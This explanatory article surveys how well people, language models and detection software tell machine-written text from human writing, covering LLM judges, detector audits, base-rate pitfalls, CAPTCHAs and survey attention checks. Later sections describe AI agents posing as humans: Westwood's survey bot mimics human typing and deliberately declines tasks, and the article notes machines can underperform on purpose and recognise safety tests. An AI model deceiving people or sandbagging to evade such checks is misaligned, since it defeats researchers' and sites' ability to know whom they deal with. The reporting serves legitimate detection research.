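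The two language models were each right in more than 90 per cent of pairs when the machine had no persona, but in fewer than 60 per cent, a little above chance, when it had one. Hager and colleagues attribute the drop to what each kind of judge relies on. A language model can use what a witness says, how coherent it is and how the witness reacts to questions, all of which a persona changes. GPTZero responds to how probable the sequence of words is, which may change much less when the machine poses as a student who likes slang. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying content and wording separately.

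GPTZero's weak result on ELIZA fits the same explanation. Its developers trained it to recognise the output of popular language models, which ELIZA's rule-based replies do not resemble. The language models recognised ELIZA every time, presumably because its replies make so little sense. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general, so it could score much lower on a new kind of system.

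Several other judges failed on the same conversations. DetectGPT, an older open detector, was right 46 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on word frequencies 47 per cent. A small neural network trained on labelled pairs reached 78 per cent, so the conversations did contain usable differences, but counting words didn't capture them. Without that result, Hager and colleagues might have concluded that there were none.

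The scores also depend on having two conversations to compare. When GPTZero labelled conversations one at a time, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent to 77. People online usually have only one conversation to go on. The best language-model judges were also released after the machines they judged, so they may have been trained on similar output. It is an open question whether they would do as well against machines of their own generation.

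### How much of the machine advantage is practice?

In a larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tests covered three language tasks (captioning images, associating words and conversing) and three vision tasks (naming an image's main colour, naming objects in it and predicting where people look).

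The 2025 manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, breaks down the results. Human judges labelled 46 per cent of machine-written captions as machine-made, but also 33 per cent of human ones, which gives a d' of about 0.34. The AI judge for this task was a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups. It caught 83 per cent of the machine captions and wrongly labelled 28 per cent of the human ones, for a d' of about 1.5, without even seeing the images. The gap was also wide for word associations, where the AI judge caught 91 per cent of the machine's answers and people caught 47 per cent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*

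In conversation, the classifier was given one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. The classifier caught 67 per cent of the machine sentences and people caught 47 per cent, and both wrongly flagged about as many human sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the meaning of the conversation and miss statistical patterns in individual sentences. Blenderbot was the hardest program for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

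But the classifiers had trained on far more labelled examples than people had seen. When Zhang and colleagues retrained them on only as many as people had received in a feedback session, people did better on captions, the classifiers did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversation. So some of the classifiers' advantage came from having more training data. It isn't clear that people could catch up with practice. Their feedback session produced no significant improvement, but it was short. The 33 AI experts in the study were better than other people at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones.

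People can still beat language models that have had no special training at telling human writing from machine writing. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes an experiment in Mainz by Sophie Körner and colleagues, who collected short self-descriptions in German from 70 people and seven chatbots. Ten human judges identified the source correctly about 83 per cent of the time, and six chatbot judges 67 per cent. People noticed that the chatbots wrote longer and stiffer texts, and they did worse once the researchers matched the texts for length. This supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation for GPT-5, since people lost accuracy when length was no longer a good cue.

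Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app. Every judge identified the machine, even though people reading finished conversations had done little better than chance. GPT-3.5 sometimes announced that it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies may also have helped the judges. The team then replaced GPT-3.5 with a Llama model whose safeguards were switched off. Judges no longer got every game right, though they did better in games with more exchanges.

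A live interrogator can affect what information the answers contain, as well as interpret it. Two witnesses who are indistinguishable when they chat about films may be easy to tell apart when asked about organic chemistry. Any claim that a machine's output matches a person's is therefore about their answers to particular questions.

### Chatbots as live interrogators

Being able to ask questions did not help chatbots tell people from machines in *When machines judge humanness*, a study from the Université Paris Cité. Seven language models each interviewed hidden witnesses one at a time, asking each up to ten questions of its own choosing. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. According to Инк, a Russian business news site, each model played a witness once with a short instruction to act human and once with a detailed persona, a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet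 and sometimes makes typos.

The interviewers identified a machine in only 3 of 98 trials, and never when it had the detailed persona. They recognised the human in 123 of 140 trials, as Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports, but mostly because they readily called everyone human. In total they were right in 126 of 238 trials, fewer than the 140 they would have got right by always answering "human".

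A tendency to answer "human" doesn't fully explain the results. The interviewers labelled 12 per cent of the people as machines but only 3 per cent of the machines, which gives a d' of about −0.7. On average, they put the probability of being human at 0.88 for the machines and 0.78 for the volunteers. So they detected some difference between people and machines but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as GPT-4 did in the experiment with the stories.

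Several differences in design may explain why this result seems to conflict with the high scores for language models in Hager and colleagues' *Inverse Turing Bench*. That study showed each judge a human and a machine together and specified that exactly one was human, so a judge that found both convincing still had to choose. The Paris interviewers saw one witness at a time and could call every one of them human.

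The Paris interviewers were also older models, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their age may matter more than the format. Several older or smaller models also did badly with Hager and colleagues' paired conversations. GPT-4 was right 48 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 40 per cent. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) had already found that those two models judged Turing test transcripts less accurately than the people who had asked the questions. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model, struggled with persona prompts.

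The Paris interviewers asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and usually based their verdicts on how authentic the witness's personality or feelings seemed. In San Diego, such questions were among the least useful. The judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* had a possible advantage because the human interrogators had sometimes typed nonsense or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions.

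The detailed persona also removed one of the easiest cues, length, by bringing the machines' answers down to an average of 39 words, compared with the volunteers' 38. The only machines the interviewers caught were recognizable by their overly neat, structured answers. Repeating the Paris interviews with models from 2026 would show how much of the failure came from the age of the interviewers and how much from the way they had to judge.

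### The best accuracy any judge could reach

Every judge so far leaves room for a better one. Probability theory gives the limit for all of them. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine produces a text x, and H(x) the probability that a person does. The total variation distance between the two sources is

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

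The best strategy for a judge who sees one text, when half of all texts are machine-made, is to name the source that is more likely to produce it. The judge is then right with probability ½ Σ max(M(x), H(x)). Since the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, this works out as

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV.

TV is zero or close to it when encoding fails, whereas a failure of readout means the judge falls well short of the limit set by TV.

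Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a related limit for detectors. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher machine score than a random human text. This is also its accuracy when it has to choose between one of each. They proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½ TV².

If TV is 0.1, for example, no detector can choose correctly more than 59.5 per cent of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as language models imitate people more closely, TV will shrink and even the best detector will do only slightly better than guessing.

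One can also use the bound in reverse, to estimate how different two sources must be. The feature model of Zhao and colleagues chose correctly in 92.5 per cent of the GPT-5 pairs. If that accuracy holds for new answers, TV must be at least about 0.61, and an ideal judge shown a single answer would be right at least about 81 per cent of the time. GPT-5's ordinary answers were thus still far from the situation that Sadasivan and colleagues described.

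Tuning a model to imitate particular people narrows the gap between its writing and theirs but hasn't closed it. *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a comparison of nine open models with real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Classifiers still told the tuned models' replies from the users' with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. Tuning corrected features such as sentence length more easily than emotional tone. The methods that made replies harder to detect also moved their meaning further from what the real users had written.

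### Small differences over many messages

Even if TV for a single text becomes very small, a judge may have more than one text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. It shows that unless the two sources are exactly alike, a judge with enough independent samples from one of them can identify it as reliably as desired. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the sources, so halving the difference requires about four times as many.

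Suppose a cue appears in 55 per cent of a machine's messages and 45 per cent of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for one message is then 0.1, and a judge can be right at most 55 per cent of the time. A judge with several messages from the same source should answer "machine" if more than half contain the cue. If the messages are independent, this judge is right about 69 per cent of the time with 25 messages, 84 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 400.

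The two theoretical results are compatible because the bound applies to whatever the judge sees. If the judge sees a batch of 100 messages, the relevant TV is the distance between batches, which is nearly 0.7 in this example. A witness in the San Diego games typically sent only about four replies, enough to raise the accuracy from 55 to 57 per cent. An investigator with a year of posts from a suspicious account has a much better chance of telling whether a machine wrote them.

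More messages help only a judge who knows whether the cue indicates a person or a machine. A judge who mistakes it for a sign of a person will be wrong 98 per cent of the time after 400 messages, and will probably feel very sure.

The calculation also assumes that each message comes independently from the average person or the average machine, but real messages come from a writer with particular habits. Suppose that people use the cue in 45 per cent of their messages on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between individuals, and that machines with different personas vary just as much around 55 per cent. With a long record, a judge could measure very precisely how often one witness uses the cue, but some people use it more than the average machine does. Even with unlimited messages from that witness, a judge who relies on this cue would be right only about 69 per cent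 of the time, no better than with 25 independent messages. To do better, the judge would need other cues, or messages from many witnesses known to be either all people or all machines.

Independence fails in more ordinary ways too. Messages in one conversation share a topic and a mood, so the tenth adds less evidence than the first. Some of an account's messages may come from its owner and others from a model, so there is no single origin to find. An operator who learns which cue a detector relies on can tell the machine to change it, and earlier messages are then weak evidence about later ones.

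Sometimes, though, a judge can identify the machine by comparing its messages. A witness may mention an only child in one message and that child's sister an hour later. Each message on its own could easily have come from a person, so a judge who treated them as independent would miss the contradiction.

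## How reliably can software identify machine-written text?

A detector is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It relies only on the finished text, unlike a program that checks for a watermark, which is a pattern the model's operator adds during generation. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are classifiers, trained on labelled examples to separate human from machine writing. The best commercial detectors today are classifiers, and they make few mistakes on unedited text from a model given plain instructions.

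### Detectors that measure predictability

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To score a finished text, the detector runs a model of its own through it and records the probability of each word that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(word i | earlier words)),

where n is the number of words. If a four-word text has word probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, its perplexity is about 2.8. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between roughly three equally likely words. Models tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity is a sign of a machine.

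Predictable wording is not a reliable sign that a machine wrote a text. A standard cover letter is very predictable even when a person writes it, and a model produces surprising text when asked for a story about a dentist on Saturn.

DetectGPT, from 2023, was designed to improve on this by making many slightly reworded copies of the text. As Hager and colleagues describe it, the detector measures how much the changes lower the text's log probability. If a model wrote the text, most of the words were already highly probable under that model, so nearly any change lowers the probability. A person's text contains less probable words, so some changes raise it. A large average drop therefore points to a machine.

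Binoculars, a detector from 2024, uses two language models to correct for unusual subject matter. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, divides that by how improbable one model's predictions are under the other, and treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing. A story about a dentist on Saturn raises both numbers, so the ratio can stay low if a machine wrote it.

Both methods depend on the scoring model resembling the one that wrote the text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested Binoculars on magazine and newspaper articles. At its strictest setting, it detected 29 of 30 articles by GPT-4o but only 3 of 30 by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. DetectGPT's failure on the San Diego conversations may have a similar cause, since Hager and colleagues ran it with a scoring model far smaller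 than the models whose text it was meant to detect.

### Classifiers trained on examples

GPTZero's developers describe their classifier in *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) but keep its architecture secret. They report training it on about 28 million documents, mostly news and web articles. The machine-written ones include texts the company generated with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

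A classifier may come to rely on incidental differences between the human-written and machine-written texts in its training data. In one dataset, the human-written scientific papers were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine-written ones had normal formatting. A classifier could score well on this dataset by looking for capital letters, but it would then fail on ordinary documents. Developers therefore have to find and remove such differences before training.

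GPTZero first removes extra white space from a submitted document and splits long documents into sections. A neural network then estimates the probabilities that the document as a whole is human-written, AI-written or mixed, and the probability that AI wrote each sentence. A last step adjusts the document probabilities, partly to reduce false positives, and the document gets the label with the highest probability. The mixed category removes an ambiguity in simpler detectors, where a score of 50 per cent could mean either that a machine wrote half the text or that the result is inconclusive.

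Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as a tool that measures predictability, as does the research organisation Epoch AI, but this doesn't match its developers' account. It is therefore less certain that GPTZero detected the San Diego personas from how probable their wording was, since its network may have learned other features too.

Pangram is also a trained classifier. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), it divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-generated, and combines these estimates into an overall score and label. Epoch AI says that Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and that its developers repeatedly apply "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong and training it further on them.

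A classifier can fail on any kind of writing that its training data didn't cover. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that GPTZero generalises poorly to text from some older, weaker language models, and that tests on data similar to the training data give overly optimistic results.

The companies' own figures need similar caution, partly because each company's product wins its own test. GPTZero's developers report that it catches at least 97 per cent of machine texts in five genres and wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of human ones, while Pangram catches only 87 per cent of machine-written abstracts. The main text and appendix of their paper are inconsistent about which models wrote the test texts. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram's developers reported that GPTZero missed 10 per cent of machine texts.

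### Independent audits

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every text, similar in content and length. A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. The table shows the percentage error rates with the cut-off set halfway up the scale.

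| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 16.1 | 37.3 | 18.8 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa (open) | 95.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

RoBERTa, an open classifier trained on the output of the much older GPT-2, misses almost no machine-written text because it labels nearly everything machine-written. Originality.ai misses between 3 and 37 per cent of machine-written text, depending on which model wrote it, so an overall accuracy figure would be a poor guide to its performance on any particular model.

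Detectors make more mistakes on short texts. Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each genre using the same texts they then scored, so their figures are best cases. Even so, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of human Amazon reviews, which average about 80 words, compared with 0.5 per cent of extracts from novels, which average nearly 1,000. It missed between 2 and 7 per cent of machine-written restaurant reviews, depending on which model wrote them, and none of the machine-written résumés. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of human texts in every genre. On passages of fewer than 50 words, however, it wrongly flagged up to 2.5 per cent of human texts in some genres, and GPTZero up to 3.3 per cent. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages that short.

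Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on text from three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. The models wrote either from a plain request or in imitation of one of these authors. The table gives errors in per cent.

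| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain request, missed | Imitated blogs, missed | Imitated fiction, missed | Imitated science, missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 4 | 0 | 19 | 5 | 29 |

The newer models were no harder to detect when they wrote in their usual style. Imitation made detection substantially harder, mainly in scientific writing, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for personal habits. Pangram missed 20 per cent of Gemini's imitations but only 5 per cent of those by each of the other two models, while Originality.ai was least effective on GPT-5.5. Sixteen of Originality.ai's nineteen false positives were fiction.

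The false positive rate could be above zero even with no errors in 495 passages. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The passages also come from only 99 people, all of them experienced writers, so they are weaker evidence about students. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine texts, but that sample is smaller.

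Detectors agree less on published texts of unknown origin. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, so at least one was wrong each time. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article AI-generated and GPTZero labelled it human. GPTZero probably missed AI-generated text in many of these, given the low false positive rates in the audits, but nobody knows who wrote the articles. Two of the researchers also wrote Pangram's technical report.

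The most useful evidence about false accusations comes from real applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on essays from 2020 to 2022, when applicants almost certainly weren't using ChatGPT. GPTZero gave a confident "AI" verdict on between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of essays each year. Because every applicant submitted at least five essays, the share of applicants with at least one flagged was higher, between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent.

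What counts as a flag matters even more. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts, GPTZero flagged 1.0 to 1.6 per cent of essays and 4.7 to 6.8 per cent of applicants. With "mixed" included, Pangram flagged up to 11.9 per cent of applicants in one year. A university that treated any trace of AI as misconduct could therefore have accused about one in eight innocent applicants.

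### Bias against people writing in a second language

Detectors gained a bad reputation in 2023. OpenAI released a classifier that January and withdrew it in July because its accuracy was low. The same year, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that detection software labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English students as AI-generated. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI later held back another detection tool, partly out of concern for students with English as a second language.

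Predictability is a likely explanation. Someone writing in a second language may use more common words and simpler constructions, which lower the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A detector that relies on perplexity will then tend to misclassify the text as machine-written. A classifier trained on enough second-language writing could learn to avoid this error.

Isley and colleagues tested for the same bias using their pre-ChatGPT essays and found no evidence of it. GPTZero's false positive rate was no higher for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English-language test. However, the essays came from one selective programme whose applicants probably write English well, and there were too few false positives to rule out a modest difference. The result shows that the severe bias of 2023 isn't inevitable, but it doesn't establish how current detectors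 treat less fluent writers.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8 per cent of human-written Arabic articles as machine-written, and ZeroGPT 38 per cent. GPTZero is 98.8 per cent accurate across 24 languages, according to its own developers.

### Edited and mixed texts

Many people now write a draft and ask a chatbot to correct it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested how this affects detection, using scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. In the Arabic study, Originality.ai flagged 88 per cent of human-written articles after two of the models had lightly polished them.

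Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the writer was allowed to do. A flag on a corrected abstract is a false accusation if the journal permits language correction, but a similar flag is correct in a course that forbids all use of AI. GPTZero's results are easy to misread because it classes "polished" human writing under "AI". In a test by its developers, GPTZero recognised 90 per cent of such texts as polished, but a teacher who reads only the main label will see "AI" on an essay that the student drafted.

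Rewriting machine-written text, by hand or with software, also lowers detection rates. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram much more resistant to this than GPTZero, but GPTZero's developers found the opposite. Their tests used different texts and different versions of the detectors, so neither ranking reliably predicts how the next versions will compare.

### Readers who know machine prose

Some people can identify machine-written articles about as well as the best software. Russell and colleagues had five people who often used chatbots for writing or editing judge 300 English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them written by language models. The readers had no training and got no feedback, yet their majority verdict was wrong about only one article. On the same articles, the detector Pangram identified 98 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of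 the human ones.

The readers were less accurate individually, catching 59 to 97 per cent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagging 1 to 12 per cent of the human ones. Voting helped because they noticed different things. If five judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99 per cent of the time.

The readers most often mentioned vocabulary, such as a model's frequent use of "crucial" and "testament", followed by sentence structure, such as lists that always have three items. They also noticed faultless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One reader noticed the names, and nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

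Four other readers, who didn't use chatbots for writing, judged the first batch and did little better than chance. They caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which gives a d' of roughly 0.1, compared with above 3 for the regular users on the same batch. The four were nearly as confident as the regular users. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine and believed people were more likely than machines to write grammatically correct sentences.

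This fits the failures of untrained judges in the San Diego and Strange Stories experiments, who mostly looked for the wrong signs. Someone who edits chatbot output every day knows that a machine wrote it, and so gets the labelled examples that other people lack. Frequent chatbot use did not reliably help interrogators in San Diego, but they saw only a few short messages, some from machines with a casual persona. Asking a chatbot questions is also different from editing its prose.

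The skill seems to depend partly on the model. One reader who had never used Claude caught 97 per cent of GPT-4o's articles but only 80 per cent of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude batch. Another took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and missed 25 of o1-Pro's 30 articles. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five readers because their backgrounds resembled that of the first reader to do well, so the experiment shows that some heavy users of chatbots have the skill but doesn't show that all of them do.

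Long experience of reading essays isn't enough to identify AI writing reliably. In a study by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers each judged up to 100 application essays. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, they would have rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70 per cent of the time. That figure treats GPTZero's labels as correct, since nobody knew the true authorship. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and GPTZero's verdict. A person whose writing sounds like a machine's may therefore lose marks without being accused of using AI.

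### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that are machine-written. If 500 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, the detector will correctly flag about 450 and wrongly flag about 5. If only 10 are machine-written, it will correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 10, so about half of its flags will be wrong.

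| | 10% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine-written essays | 100 | 10 |
| Machine-written essays flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

When only 1 per cent of the essays are machine-written, false flags outnumber true ones.

A flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the essay by the catch rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 here. Odds of 1 to 9 before the flag become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 11.

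Odds of 10 to 1 that a flagged essay is machine-written are still weak grounds for punishing someone, because one flagged student in eleven is innocent. If 10 per cent of essays are machine-written, being 99 per cent sure about a flagged essay requires a detector with the same catch rate that wrongly flags no more than about 0.1 per cent of human essays. Showing that a detector is that accurate requires testing it on roughly 3,000 independent human texts without a single error, many more than Epoch AI used. The texts would also have to resemble the accused student's work in length, subject and style.

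Checking an essay with a second detector may not help much, since both may react to the same features. Other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay, is more useful. The individual sentences a detector highlights are poor evidence. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, has said that it wrongly flags 4 per cent of sentences, according to Bloomberg. At that rate, an honest essay of 25 sentences will contain one false flag on average.

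Estimating how many essays in a large collection are machine-written is easier, because it doesn't require knowing which flags are wrong. If the error rates are known, one can correct for them:

machine-written share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate).

In the left-hand column, the detector flags 9.9 per cent of all essays, and the formula gives (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 10 per cent. When the share of machine-written essays is small, a slight error in the false positive rate can change the estimate considerably. In the right-hand column, the detector flags 1.89 per cent, and the formula correctly gives 1 per cent. But if the true false positive rate were 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same number of flags would mean that about 1.6 per cent of the essays were machine-written.

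In the admissions data, GPTZero confidently labelled 29.4 per cent of the 2025 essays as AI-written, after flagging at most 0.3 per cent in any year before ChatGPT. False positives can explain very little of that increase, and the true share is probably higher because detectors also miss some machine-written essays. In a pool of 5,000 such essays, GPTZero would flag about 1,470, and at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, roughly ten of those flags would be wrong. Those errors hardly affect the estimate, but an admissions office that rejected every applicant with a flagged essay would turn away up to ten people who had written their own, without knowing which they were.

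## Which tasks still separate people from machines?

A website or survey company can choose a task that people and machines do differently, whereas a detector has to work with whatever text someone submits.

Success at a task that people do better than machines is a sign of a person, but only until machines catch up, and tasks that machines can't do are obvious targets for AI researchers. Further progress in AI doesn't spoil a test that machines already do better, where success is a sign of a machine. But a machine can fail on purpose, as Turing foresaw when he had his machine pause for half a minute and then get a sum wrong.

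Suppose 2 per cent of people and 80 per cent of machines can translate a paragraph into Mandarin. A correct translation then multiplies the odds that the respondent is a machine by 40, and a failure divides them by about five. If the machines are told to decline as often as people fail, neither result helps to identify the respondent. The tester sees the same "sorry, I don't know" from a person who can't do the task and a machine that is holding back. A person who knows no Mandarin, however, can't produce the translation to pass as a machine. Deliberate underperformance therefore limits any origin test that looks for superhuman ability. A related problem arises when a model recognises that it is undergoing a safety test.

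### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website sets to keep programs out. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It is a kind of reversed Turing test because the judge is a program. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who set out the idea in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), expected that programs might eventually solve the puzzles. They saw either outcome as a gain, because a CAPTCHA that programs couldn't solve would keep them out, and breaking a good one would mean solving an open problem in AI.

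Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. In 2014 Google engineers reported a neural network that read the company's hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Many websites moved to image grids, in which visitors click every square that contains an object such as a traffic light. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) timed 1,400 people and compared their results with published results for programs. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got 50 to 84 per cent right, while programs took less than a second and were almost never wrong. On Google's image grids, people scored 81 per cent in 15 to 26 seconds, and programs scored 85 per cent in about 17. A site relying only on these puzzles would have turned away a larger share of people than of the best programs.

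Some sites now assess how visitors behave instead of setting them a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visitor on their behaviour and on signals from their browser and device, and the site's owner decides what to do about low scores. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) included reCAPTCHA v3 among twelve ways of detecting machines in a survey. It flagged fewer than 2 per cent of people the researchers had met in person, and more than 40 per cent of commercial AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence of a machine, but a machine could still get a good score.

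Puzzle designers have turned to tasks that require several steps of looking, clicking and dragging. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested browser agents, which operate a web browser as a person would, on 20 modern types of puzzle. It left out distorted text and simple image classification because even basic programs can solve them. People solved 93.3 per cent of the puzzles, while the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40 per cent.

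An agent that solves a CAPTCHA 40 per cent of the time will get through within three attempts 78 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. At a 60 per cent success rate, that rises to 94 per cent. *COGNITION* (2025) therefore treats 40 per cent on a single attempt as a working threshold for a usable CAPTCHA. By that standard, some types had already failed in December 2025, while puzzles that involved counting dice or matching rotations remained practically unsolvable for the models tested.

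The results were still uneven in June 2026, when *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten families of interactive puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean web pages but made mistakes when it had to click icons in a given order or rearrange a board. On pages with added distractions, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in five of the families, including the text puzzles, but only 22 per cent of the icon puzzles and 26 per cent of the board puzzles. *HLL* attributes such errors to trouble coordinating perception with action, rather than to poor image recognition alone. Both models date from early 2026, so the gap may already be smaller. Some designers would rather replace the puzzles with credentials that prove a visitor is a person.

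### Attention checks in surveys

Online surveys pay respondents small sums, so anyone who could automate the answers would have a reason to do it. Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree", to catch people who click without reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks made sense when the main worry was human error. Language models read every line, so they tend to pass the checks, and the respondents who fail now tend to be tired people.

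In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers online surveys as a person would. One part reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which receives a record of its earlier answers and a persona with an age, education, income and home state. A single prompt of about 500 words instructs it to answer as that person would. Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, with a new persona every time. The program made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent.

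Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people. The program declined 97.7 per cent of them. It always refused to write code in the programming language FORTRAN, and attempted a calculus problem only 12 per cent of the time, mostly when its persona had a postgraduate degree. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

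The machine was less convincing at hiding its general knowledge. Asked for the capitals of all 50 US states, it got 75 per cent right, which Westwood considers too good for a typical person. Personas without a high school diploma got 30 per cent right, and those with postgraduate degrees got 95.5 per cent. To underperform convincingly, a machine must accurately estimate how badly a particular kind of person would do, and this one's estimates were sometimes wrong.

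Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than going undetected on a survey platform. A platform keeps a history of each account, verifies devices and looks for unusual patterns across surveys, and Westwood's program faced none of these checks. They also complain that nobody can reproduce the result because he withheld his code. PNAS, which had published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. One of its authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise the company. But their distinction is sound, because Westwood showed that a machine can complete a survey undetected by the usual questions, not how many machines are doing so.

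Estimates of that number vary greatly between platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not human, but about 16 per cent of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detection tool had correctly classified all 125 machine-completed and 124 human-completed surveys in a trial. Westwood, who declined to take part, noted that the company has a financial interest and that outsiders can't examine the tool.

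Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published their materials and gave the same survey to 211 people in person. Some of their twelve tests were useless because more than 16 per cent of these people failed them. Without this comparison group, researchers could have mistaken those failures for evidence that many respondents were machines. The team kept the five tests that worked best and flagged anyone who failed at least one. This flagged 2.4 per cent of the people surveyed in person, 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

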